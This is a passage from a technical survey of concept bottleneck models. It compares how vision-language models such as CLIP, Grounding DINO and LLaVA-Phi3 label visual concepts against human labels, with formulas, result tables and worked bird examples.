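Take the Savannah sparrow from the first example, with its striped chest in shadow, and suppose that this bird has a warm-coloured eyebrow too. Both concepts are then present, and an ideal labeller would mark both. With made-up numbers, the three kinds of VLM might return the following:

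| What the VLM does | "striped chest" | "warm-coloured eyebrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Scores similarity | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Draws boxes | box with confidence 0.32 | box with confidence 0.20 |
| Answers questions | "Yes" | "No" |

### Similarity as the activation itself

The simplest method uses the similarity score as the concept activation. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that is already trained and look for a direction in its embedding space for each concept. If they have labelled examples, they take 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings, and use the vector perpendicular to the boundary. The examples can come from a different dataset. If there are none, and the network is CLIP's image encoder, they use CLIP's embedding of the concept's name instead. Either way, the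 activation of concept j for an image with embedding v is its projection onto the concept's vector $t_j$:

$$\hat c_j = \frac{v\cdot t_j}{\|t_j\|^2}$$

When both vectors have length 1, this is the cosine similarity, so the sparrow's activations are 0.27 and 0.25. A sparse linear head then predicts the answer from these numbers.

LaBo, the system by Yang and colleagues that selects distinctive and varied concepts, also uses the product of the two embeddings and trains no concept extractor. Its head passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so no concept can count directly against a class. A weight starts higher if GPT-3 proposed the concept for that class, which helps when there are few training images. LaBo beat a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings by an average of 11.7 points with one training image per class, but trailed it by 1.7 points with all the images.

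Computing similarity scores takes little computation. For 4,800 bird photographs and 112 concepts, CLIP embeds 4,800 images and 112 phrases, and multiplying the embeddings gives all 537,600 scores. However, CLIP also has to process every new image at prediction time, which Debole and colleagues say adds considerable computation.

On CIFAR-100, Post-hoc CBM reached 60.0% accuracy with CLIP's text embeddings and 52.0% with labelled examples. The text version used 527 concepts and the other used 170, so the higher accuracy does not show that CLIP recognised the concepts better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil", a possible sign of melanoma. For skin lesions, they used labelled examples of eight concepts and got an AUC of 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963.

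### What a similarity score misses

CLIP's image embeddings lie in a different region of the space from its text embeddings, so even a good match has only a modest cosine similarity and the scores fall in a narrow range. This makes explanations hard to read. In Srivastava and colleagues' breakdown of LaBo's prediction for one bird, the five largest concept contributions were 0.02 each, while its thousands of other concepts together contributed 41.25.

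The score also measures how well the whole image matches the whole phrase. CLIP can usually match a picture to its caption without identifying which part of a bird is black. The phrases "black wings and a white belly" and "white wings and a black belly" contain the same words, so both may score highly on the same bird. This is a serious weakness on CUB, where most concepts pair a colour or pattern with a body part.

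Negation causes a similar problem. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so CLIP's training data contains few examples that distinguish "with stripes" from "without stripes". As a result, "without stripes" can score highly on a striped bird just because it mentions stripes.

### Similarity as a target for another network

Label-free CBM uses CLIP's scores to train a separate extractor. Oikarinen and colleagues first compute CLIP's score for every training image and concept. They then take another network, such as one trained to recognise birds, freeze it, and add a linear layer with one output per concept. Training adjusts this layer so that each output rises and falls from image to image as CLIP's score for that concept does. For k concepts, the loss is

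$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar p_j^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_j^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar p_j^{\,3}\|}$$

$p_j$ is the list of CLIP's scores for concept j on all the training images, and $q_j$ is the list of the new layer's outputs for the same images. The bar means shifting and scaling a list so that its mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1, and the cube applies to each number separately. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists match perfectly.

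Rescaling makes the scores of different concepts comparable. Suppose that CLIP's scores for "striped chest" average 0.24 over the training images and those for "warm-coloured eyebrow" average 0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sparrow's scores of 0.27 and 0.25 then become 1.5 and 0. The score for the stripes is well above average, but the score for the eyebrow is only average. CLIP has failed to detect this small feature, and an extractor trained on these scores learns to make the same mistake.

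Cubing the scores gives the most weight to the clearest examples. When the two lists agree, an image 3 standard deviations above the mean adds 9 times as much to an ordinary cosine similarity as an image 1 standard deviation above it, and 729 times as much with the cube. The extractor therefore has to match CLIP on the images with extreme scores, while small differences among the others hardly matter.

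Oikarinen and colleagues tested this measure on a network whose output neurons each stand for a known class. They used it to guess each neuron's class from CLIP's scores. Averaged over four sets of images, the cubed version was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Because of the rescaling, an activation of 0 means that a concept is as present as in the average image, not that it is absent. In one example, the model misclassified a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the activation for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting this activation to 0 corrected the prediction.

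Training took from a few minutes to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Most of that time went into computing embeddings, which researchers can save and reuse. The finished model doesn't need CLIP unless it uses CLIP's image encoder as its frozen network, as Oikarinen and colleagues' CIFAR models did. But the extractor also does poorly on concepts that CLIP recognises poorly, and for specialised fields such as medicine, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human concept labels where available.

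### Boxes from an object detector

A detector has to indicate where in the image a concept appears. VLG-CBM, the model by Srivastava and colleagues, uses Grounding DINO, which takes an image and a list of phrases and returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence. The researchers convert the boxes into labels in three steps:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is not above 0.15.
2. Delete any concept that has no remaining box in any training image.
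3. Label a concept 1 for an image if it has at least one box there, and 0 otherwise.

They then train a linear layer on a frozen network's embeddings to predict these labels. For a label o and a predicted probability ĉ, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell(\hat c, o) = -o\log\hat c-(1-o)\log(1-\hat c)$$

Most concepts are absent from most images, so the researchers also rescale the loss to keep the many zeros from dominating.

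The researchers also use the boxes to crop some training images. They crop each of these images to one randomly chosen box and set the label of every concept except that box's to 0. The sparrow's photograph could also provide a picture of its chest alone, labelled only "striped chest". An extractor that inferred stripes from the grass around the bird would get this example wrong. Cropping also introduces label errors, because the colour of the chest is still visible but is labelled 0.

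The evidence that VLG-CBM depends less on the background is weak. On CUB, it classified 75.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. When the birds appeared against different backgrounds, both scored 69.8%, so VLG-CBM lost 6.0 points and the ordinary network lost 6.9. VLG-CBM used the same network, frozen, which limits what the crops could change.

The detector has to process every training image but no new ones. It is weakest on small parts. If the sparrow were farther away, its eyebrow might cover only a few pixels, and the detector's confidence could fall below the cut-off. When the cut-off on CUB was raised from 0.10 to 0.20, the detector found 87% of the concepts present instead of 99%, and its positive labels were no more reliable. Other CUB concepts, such as "medium size" and "perching-like", describe the whole bird, so there is no part to put a box around.

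Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw", "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the filtered bird vocabulary. The detector must have drawn a sufficiently confident box for each of these at least once. Srivastava and colleagues had expected it to remove concepts that nobody can see, since these should never get a box.

### Labels that reveal the class

In VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues give the detector only the concepts that the language model listed for the image's true class, and label all other concepts 0. Suppose the language model listed "warm-coloured eyebrow" for Le Conte's sparrow but not for the Savannah sparrow. The detector would find the eyebrow in the photograph of the Savannah sparrow with a confidence of 0.20, above the cut-off, but the label is 0 because VLG-CBM doesn't run the detector for that concept.

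In symbols, the label of concept j for an image x of class y is

$$o_j(x) = M_{yj}\,d_j(x)$$

where $M_{yj}$ is 1 if concept j is on the list for class y and 0 otherwise, and $d_j(x)$ is 1 if the detector would find the concept in the image. The label therefore depends on the answer that the CBM is supposed to predict.

This adds information about the class even if the detector is perfect. Suppose that the two sparrows are equally common, that stripes are visible in half of the photographs of each, and that only the Savannah sparrow's list includes "striped chest". Seeing stripes then gives no clue to the species. But the label is 1 for half of the Savannah photographs and for none of the others. A label of 1 identifies the species with certainty, and a label of 0 leaves a one-in-three chance that it is a Savannah sparrow. On average, the label carries

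$$1-\tfrac34\left(-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23\right)=0.31\text{ bits}$$

about the species, while the true concept carries none. A careless detector makes this worse. If it drew a box every time, the label would simply be the species, a full bit. The concept's name would then hardly matter, because any word on the same list would produce the same labels.

An extractor has to recognise the species to predict such labels well, and it will seem accurate if researchers test it against labels made in the same way. Corrections can also mislead the model, because a head trained on these labels can treat "striped chest" as proof of a Savannah sparrow. A user who sees stripes on a Le Conte's sparrow and corrects the activation would then push the model towards the wrong species.

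VLG-CBM gives its detector, Grounding DINO, only the concepts listed for the image's true class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a source of leakage, although the shorter list saves computation and prevents false detections of concepts that the class never has. In newer work, Shi and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO with another detector, OWLv2, but still restrict the list to the true class's concepts.

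### Yes-or-no questions

A VLM that can chat can be asked directly whether an image shows a concept, without using a similarity score or a bounding box. As a baseline, Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small model they ran locally, whether each training image contained each concept, and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". If it replied with something else, they gave it the start of a sentence to complete with one of the two words. If the reply was still unclear, they recorded a 0, the same label as for an absent concept. They then trained an ordinary extractor on the answers, so the finished CBM runs without the VLM.

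Questions can express distinctions that a similarity score handles badly, such as whether a bird's stripes are on its chest rather than its back. The main drawback is that the VLM must answer a separate question for each concept in each image. CUB's 4,800 training photographs and 112 concepts require 537,600 questions, whereas CLIP needs fewer than 5,000 embeddings. A VLM can also hallucinate, answering "Yes" about something that is not in the picture, and a yes-or-no answer alone doesn't include a box marking the concept's location that a person could check.

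The prompt that Debole and colleagues used also reveals the class, because it begins by stating what the image shows. If the prompt says that the bird is a Savannah sparrow, the VLM can answer "Yes" to "striped chest" from general knowledge even when the bird is facing away. That answer would count as correct on CUB, where every photograph of a species has the same labels. On CelebA, where the CBM has to predict a person's gender, the same template would include the gender in every question about a moustache or lipstick. Removing the first sentence would keep the class out of the prompt, although the VLM might still recognise the species and answer from general knowledge.

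De Santis and colleagues reduce the number of questions in two ways. They show GPT-4.1, a much larger model, 25 images in a five-by-five grid and ask which contain the concept. They also label only about 1,000 images per concept, which takes about 40 grids, because they judged labelling every image too expensive. Asking about a grid is slightly less accurate than asking about one image at a time, and the loss is probably larger for small features such as an eyebrow, since each image fills only a twenty-fifth of the grid.

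The choice of images matters when there are so few. Each concept in their method comes from a unit in a trained network, so they can pick up to 500 images that strongly activate the unit and an equal number that do not activate it. Half of the second group are random, and the other half closely resemble the first group, which gives the extractor difficult cases to learn from. They spread both groups across the classes so that the labels do not favour particular ones.

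Most pairs of an image and a concept still have no label, and the loss simply skips them. If Ω is the set of pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled, $\hat c_{ij}$ is the predicted probability of concept j in image i, and $o_{ij}$ is its label, the extractor minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\ell(\hat c_{ij}, o_{ij})$$

where ℓ is the same binary cross-entropy as in VLG-CBM, with extra weight for whichever label is rarer. If nobody asks about the sparrow's eyebrow, the photograph has no effect on what the extractor learns about eyebrows, whereas VLG-CBM would use it as an example of a bird without one.

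## How well machine-labelled concepts match human ones

Researchers can check a VLM's labels only on images that people have also labelled, and the comparison is fair only if both use the same concepts. Debole and colleagues therefore gave every model the dataset's own vocabulary and only tidied the names by hand, for example changing "has_wing_color::white" to "white wing". Each concept then had a human label to compare with, and nobody could blame a poor result on a badly chosen vocabulary.

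### Three labellers on three datasets

The study tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, the small chat model. The table gives the precision and recall of their labels, averaged over the concepts:

| VLM | Shapes3D, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
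| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which normally give "present" and "absent" equal weight. If so, guessing would score about 0.5 on CelebA and CUB, and CLIP's labels for the birds in CUB are hardly better than guesses. Shapes3D has a lower baseline because each image has exactly one option from each group, such as one wall colour and one object shape. Picking an option at random from each group would be right about 12% of the time, and LLaVA-Phi3 barely exceeded that. Grounding DINO found most of the concepts in the Shapes3D images, but it also drew so many boxes for absent concepts that fewer than one in five of its "present" labels was right.

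CLIP's figures overstate how well it would label concepts for a CBM built without human labels, because Debole and colleagues used human labels from part of the test set to fit a cut-off for each concept's similarity scores.

The VLMs did worst on Shapes3D, even though its images are the simplest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated rooms look too different from the pictures the VLMs were trained on, since any VLM must have seen plenty of red things and cubes. Some of the concept names are also hard to apply because the vocabulary divides size into eight steps from "miniscule" to "enormous". A person looking at a single image could not reliably tell "slightly big" from "big" either.

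The high scores on CUB call for some caution, because the human labels depend only on the species, which LLaVA-Phi3's prompt reveals. Grounding DINO's input may also have revealed the labels. If the test followed VLG-CBM in searching only for the true class's concepts, and took those concepts from CUB's own labels, the search lists already contained the right answers. A precision of 0.97 would then be little evidence that the detector can recognise "buff upperparts" on an unknown bird.

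### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs with each kind of label and compared them with a CBM trained on human labels. In May 2026, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, published a similar comparison without the LLaVA-Phi3 model. The table shows the F1 score on the task from the first study, and a concept score from each study:

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept score, first study | Concept score, May 2026 |
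|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| | CBM with LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | – |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
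| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| | CBM with LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | – |
| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | CBM with LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | – |

Both studies describe their concept score as the AUC, for which random guessing scores 0.5. LaBo's score on Shapes3D is 0.31 in one study and 0.72 in the other, although its task F1 (0.76) and disentanglement (0.28) are the same in both. The difference did not arise when the first study was revised, because Debole and colleagues had already reported 0.31 in their 2025 preprint.

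An AUC of 0.31 would mean that LaBo usually ranks images without a concept above images with it. The lower figures are more likely to be areas under the *precision-recall curve*, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. On that measure, guessing scores the same as the share of positive labels, which is 14% on Shapes3D, 22% on CelebA and 20% on CUB. Every figure in the first concept column is higher than these baselines. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so this is an inference, but only the scores from May 2026 behave like AUCs.

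The main finding holds whichever column is right. On CelebA, every VLM-labelled CBM predicted gender at least as well as the CBM with human labels, although their concepts were much less accurate. On CUB, Label-free CBM identified species almost as well as the human-labelled model, although its concepts ranked the photographs slightly worse than chance. VLG-CBM had far better concepts than Label-free CBM but a lower task score, so choosing between the two by task score would favour the model with worse concepts.

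On Shapes3D, where the task is to spot a red pill, poor concepts did hurt some models' task performance. Only one image in 40 shows a red pill, so a model that never predicted one would score about 0.49 if the task F1 is averaged over both answers, as it is in the May 2026 paper. VLG-CBM and the model with LLaVA-Phi3 labels scored only slightly higher.

The May 2026 paper adds a dataset of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The concepts are seven types of lesion, and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant. Concept AUC was 0.57 for LaBo, 0.56 for Label-free CBM and 0.50 for VLG-CBM, compared with 0.91 for a CBM trained on human labels. Their task F1 scores were also lower, between 0.43 and 0.57, compared with 0.68 with human labels.

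The fixed vocabulary probably put the VLM-labelled models at a disadvantage on the task. For CUB, the original Label-free CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000, and all three had higher task scores than in this study. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information about the answer through, which fits the earlier results with random concepts. Another likely cause of LaBo's very low score on CUB is that it was the only model in the comparison that did not use a network already trained on these birds.

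### What the activations responded to

In the disentanglement analysis of the two CLIP-based models on Shapes3D, the activation for "green object" also carried information about green floors, green walls and everything lime-coloured, as expected from a similarity score for the whole image. The activations contained hardly any information about object shape that the analysis could attribute to a single concept. Label-free CBM still identified the red pills, so its head must have combined the 42 activations in a way that their names do not explain.

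On CelebA, the most entangled concepts in the CLIP-based models were "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling". With LLaVA-Phi3's labels, they were "goatee" and "wearing lipstick". Disentanglement ranged from 0.21 to 0.39 for the VLM-labelled models, compared with 0.74 with human labels. Only VLG-CBM on CUB came close to its human-labelled counterpart, at 0.60 compared with 0.75.

The results for leakage are less consistent. On Shapes3D, the LEAK score was 0.81 for LaBo and 0.64 for Label-free CBM, compared with 0.18 for the model with human labels. On CelebA, it was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 with LLaVA-Phi3's labels, while LaBo's 0.42 was almost the same as the human-labelled model's 0.41. On CUB, the human-labelled model leaked most, with 0.10, and no VLM-labelled model exceeded 0.02. Concepts that are mostly wrong can also score close to 0, so the low CUB scores do not show that the VLMs' bird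 concepts were better.

Debole and colleagues also tested the LEAK score on simulated concepts. It stayed at about 0.02 or below for random and noisy concepts, and reached 0.96 when every concept was a lightly disguised copy of the answer. When they mixed the concepts with one another, the score was between 0.58 and 0.60 whether the mixing was slight or complete. LEAK therefore detected mixing in this test but did not measure the amount.

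Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy and disentanglement had a rank correlation of 0.86. Task F1 correlated with LEAK at 0.64 overall and at 0.97 on CUB, but the two were not correlated on either of the other two datasets individually. The 75 models are five repeats each of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so they provide less evidence for these correlations than 75 independent models would.

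### When wrong labels do no harm

A model can still learn the right concept from a wrong label. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when a wrong label leads to a wrong concept, for the common case where the extractor is a linear layer on a frozen network.

For the concept "boat", let c be 1 if image x contains a boat and 0 if it doesn't, and let o be the VLM's label. The error δ = o − c is 1 if the VLM wrongly labels a boat as present, −1 if it wrongly labels one as absent, and 0 if the label is correct. The frozen network turns the image into numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, and the extractor computes its activation ĉ from a weighted sum of them.

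1. Training on the VLM's labels changes the weight on $z_j$ in proportion to the average of (ĉ − o)z_j over the images. This is true of both squared error and cross-entropy. Training ends when the average is zero for every j.
2. Training on the true labels would end when the average of (ĉ − c)z_j is zero for every j.
3. Since ĉ − c = (ĉ − o) + δ, the extractor trained on the VLM's labels satisfies

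$$\text{mean}\big[(\hat c-c)\,z_j\big]=\underbrace{\text{mean}\big[(\hat c-o)\,z_j\big]}_{0}+\text{mean}\big[\delta\,z_j\big]$$

4. If the average of δz_j is also zero for every j, the true labels would not change any weight. The extractor is then as good as one trained on perfect labels, since these losses have no false minima for a linear layer.

Suppose a VLM labels 200 images for the concept "boat" and makes 40 mistakes, 20 of them false "present" labels and 20 false "absent" labels. Let z be 1 for images with water and −1 for images without. If all the false "present" labels are on pictures of water without boats and all the false "absent" labels are on boats in dry dock, every error δ has the same sign as z. The average of δz is then 40/200 = 0.2, and the extractor gives too much weight to water. If each kind of error is instead split evenly between images with and without water, the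 average is (10 − 10 − 10 + 10)/200 = 0, and the same number of mistakes no longer makes the extractor give too much weight to water.

Even random errors do not quite meet the condition for every feature. A false "present" can occur only where there is no boat, so the errors are always correlated with features that indicate boats. Random errors are still mostly harmless because images with a boat have a higher average label than images without one. If 25% of the labels flip at random, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The extractor's outputs move towards the middle, but a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two groups. The outputs are no longer reliable as probabilities, and the extractor needs enough images for the errors to average out.

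### Replacing the learned head with the true rule

To test this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to assign an image of a single object to one of 36 classes. Because they knew the rule linking concepts to classes, they could give each CBM two heads in turn. One head learned from the CBM's own activations, so it could adapt to whatever they contained. The other applied the true rule, which works only if the activations represent the concepts they are named after.

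| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned head | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Labels with a quarter of their values wrong produced almost perfect concepts, as expected from the argument. Labels from the three VLMs did not produce almost perfect concepts, but the results with learned heads showed no sign of this. When the true rule replaced the learned head, VLG-CBM was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time.

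VLG-CBM's concept accuracy is 85%, but it scores only 4% under the true rule. The gap probably arises because most concepts are absent from any one image, since an object has only one shape, one colour and one texture. Grounding DINO labelled a few concepts perfectly, including "triangle" and "blue", but generally failed to detect the others in drawings on a white background. An extractor trained on such labels can be right about most concepts by outputting "absent", but the rule then can't distinguish the classes.

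The study's other measures of concept quality were less convincing. One compares the direction in embedding space that the extractor learned for a concept with the direction learned from true labels. This similarity was only 0.02 for both VLG-CBM and the model trained with random errors, although the latter's concepts were 98% accurate. Another measure ranks the VLMs by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. The correlation averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues would prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. Under the true rule, the order was reversed. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but such small differences are weak evidence of which labeller is best.

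Systematic errors also occur on real images. On the first 50 concepts of CUB, the errors of all three VLMs correlated with the network's activations to a statistically significant degree. When the researchers instead flipped 40% of the human labels at random, they found few significant correlations, no more than expected by chance. They did not repeat the test with a true rule on CUB, so it is unknown how much damage the errors do there.

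### Concepts learned from a different set of images

Another way to avoid labelling the task's images is to learn each concept from an existing labelled collection, as Post-hoc CBM can. The labels may then be perfect, but "striped" can look different in the new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known result on learning from one dataset and predicting on another:

$$J_{task}\ \le\ J_{source}+\tfrac12\,\hat d+\Omega+\lambda$$

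J is the average absolute error of the concept predictions, on the task's images and on the source collection respectively. d̂ is the divergence, introduced earlier, between these two sets of images. Ω accounts for the limited number of images and shrinks as that number grows. λ is the lowest combined error that a single extractor can achieve on both sets. The researchers assume that the concept means the same thing in both sets and that one extractor can recognise it in both, which makes λ small. With Ω and λ roughly constant, the divergence indicates how much worse the concept predictions may become.

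They tested this on Elements by learning the concepts from four sets of images, always with true labels:

| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all showing the concept | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one showing it | 82% | 89% | 85% |
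| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 21% |

The learned head again scored 100% every time. An extractor that recognised stripes in abstract patterns 98% of the time was therefore not much use for recognising striped squares. Neither its accuracy on the patterns nor the CBM's task accuracy showed this problem.

Concept accuracy can also understate how well the extractor learned the concepts, as the second row shows. The extractor was right about only 70% of the concepts, yet the true rule worked almost perfectly. The extractor's learned directions were nearly identical to the correct ones (a similarity of 0.97), so the activations probably ranked the shapes, colours and textures correctly while the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place.

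The bound is too loose to predict the size of the error. If a classifier confuses the two sets of images 10% of the time, d̂ is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and the bound adds 0.8 to an error that cannot exceed 1 for activations between 0 and 1. The divergence is more useful for comparing possible source collections. On Elements, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9.

The similar result on CUB, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence than it appears. To imitate a task without concept labels, the researchers took images that show a concept from one collection and images that lack it from the other, matching concepts such as "beak" in Broden and "bill" in CUB. An extractor could then separate "present" from "absent" by learning which collection an image came from. This shortcut is easiest when the collections look most different, so the design itself would link large divergences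 to large errors.

### Do newer models label better?

Most of these results come from old or small VLMs. CLIP dates from 2021, and even the May 2026 comparison took its machine labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO. Debole and colleagues considered larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision, which might label more accurately, but left them out because VLM-labelled CBMs rarely use them due to their cost. Tapli and colleagues list the effect of VLM choice on CBMs as an open problem that lacks systematic research.

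The newest labeller in either study is DINOv3, from 2025. On Elements, using it instead of CLIP raised accuracy under the true rule from 54% to 78%, closer to the result with human labels, but raised concept accuracy only from 56% to 58%. Elements is a single synthetic dataset. DINOv3 also labels images by similarity scores, as CLIP does, so its results are not evidence about large chat models such as GPT-4.1, which De Santis and colleagues already use to label concepts.

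Stronger models should remove some of the errors described here. Recognising a cube or a red wall in a computer-generated room is easy, so the failures on Shapes3D probably reflect the limits of these VLMs more than the difficulty of the images. Identifying types of skin lesion is harder because it takes medical training. On CUB, some disagreement would remain even with a perfect labeller, because the human labels describe the species and not the individual photograph.

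## Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

CLIP's labels for the birds in CUB are hardly better than guesses, and its errors are systematic, so adding more images does not average them out. A small set of human labels can either adjust the VLM's score for each concept or replace those scores entirely, in which case the VLM is used only to find images that look alike.

### Adjusting CLIP's scores

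Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, adjust the scores. They found that CLIP tends to extend a bird's main colour to its whole body, so a mostly orange bird also scores highly for an orange wing or tail. Their remedy leaves CLIP unchanged and adds one trainable linear layer beside it. The scores for image x become

$$C(x) = \text{CLIP's similarity scores} + W\,h(x)$$

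where h(x) is a list of 768 numbers, the average of CLIP's internal features over all parts of the image. The matrix W can raise or lower the score of each concept. A linear head then predicts the class from C(x).

Each training batch consists of pairs of images. The two images in a pair belong to the same class, and every pair comes from a different class. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

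1. The concept loss compares an image's scores with its human labels. It is zero for images without labels.
2. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy on the predicted class.
3. The contrastive loss makes the scores of the two images in a pair similar to each other and different from those of other classes.

For images i and j in a pair, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(C_i,C_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m\ne i}\exp(\text{sim}(C_i,C_m)/\tau)}$$

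where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. This loss spreads the human labels to other images. If a person labels one photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the concept loss corrects its scores, and the contrastive loss pulls the scores of other Savannah sparrows towards them.

The table compares CLIP's own scores with the adjusted ones. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, and RIVAL is a simpler collection with 18 concepts.

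| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 (30% of all images) | 24.4% → 63.5% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 (1.4%) | 49.0% → 81.1% | 90.1% → 93.2% |
| RIVAL | 8 (0.1%) | 58.9% → 77.5% | 95.6% → 98.5% |

The concept scores must measure something stricter than plain accuracy, because most of CUB's 312 concepts are absent from any one bird, and always answering "absent" would give a plain accuracy far above 24%. The few labels used on CUB still amount to 1,800 fully labelled photographs. On images of white blood cells, the method used half of all the labels and raised accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of an ordinary classifier.

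When Selvaraj and colleagues instead fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP for LaBo with the same labels, class accuracy was similar but concept accuracy was lower, especially with few labels.

The contrastive loss pushes classes apart even when they share most of their concepts. Suppose the scores of one Savannah sparrow have a similarity of 0.9 to those of another Savannah sparrow and 0.8 to those of a Le Conte's sparrow. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.31. It falls to 0.02 if the similarity to the Le Conte's sparrow drops to 0.5, whether or not the two species differ that much. The loss therefore rewards scores that leak information about the species, and CUB's species-level labels make such scores look accurate.

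### Copying labels from similar images

A simpler way to spread labels is to copy them from the nearest labelled images. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this with features from an image encoder. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, object that features learned from everyday photographs are a poor guide to similarity between medical scans, so they adapt the features to the task. They also give closer neighbours more weight. If $d_i$ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, its weight is

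$$\omega_i = \frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

If an image is at distance 1 from a scan that shows a concept and distance 3 from one that does not, it gets the label 0.75. The weights add up to 1 however far away the neighbours are, so a label of 0.5 can mean either that the image lies halfway between a scan with the concept and one without it, or that it is unlike any scan that people have labelled.

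### A Gaussian process with two images

A *Gaussian process* separates these two situations by predicting both a value and a variance, which measures how uncertain the value is. The standard textbook is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The process assumes that images with similar embeddings have similar values, and a *kernel* defines how fast this similarity fades with distance. A common choice is

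$$k(z,z') = \alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where ρ sets how far a label reaches. Let **y** be the list of known values, K the kernel between every two labelled images, and **k** the kernel between the new image and each labelled one. If the average value is 0 beforehand and the labels contain no noise, the standard formulas, which *ReBOL* (2026) also uses for document search, reduce to

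$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \alpha^2-\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Suppose a person has labelled two photographs for "striped chest". Photograph A has stripes (+1), photograph B does not (−1), and their embeddings are 2 apart. With α = ρ = 1, the kernel between them is exp(−2) = 0.14. A new photograph lies between them, 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, so its kernel values are 0.88 and 0.32. In this symmetric case, the mean is simply (0.88 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.14) = 0.65. The same formulas give the other rows:

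| New photograph | Distance to A | Distance to B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Halfway | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Far from both | 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last two photographs have nearly the same mean, but the variance shows that the labels say almost nothing about the last one.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) tried this with real photographs in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*. Given one labelled rabbit, their process assigned a new rabbit a probability of 0.96 of belonging to the same concept. Adding a dog as a counterexample lowered the probability to 0.60, because the network's embeddings place dogs and rabbits fairly close together.

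### One Gaussian process per concept

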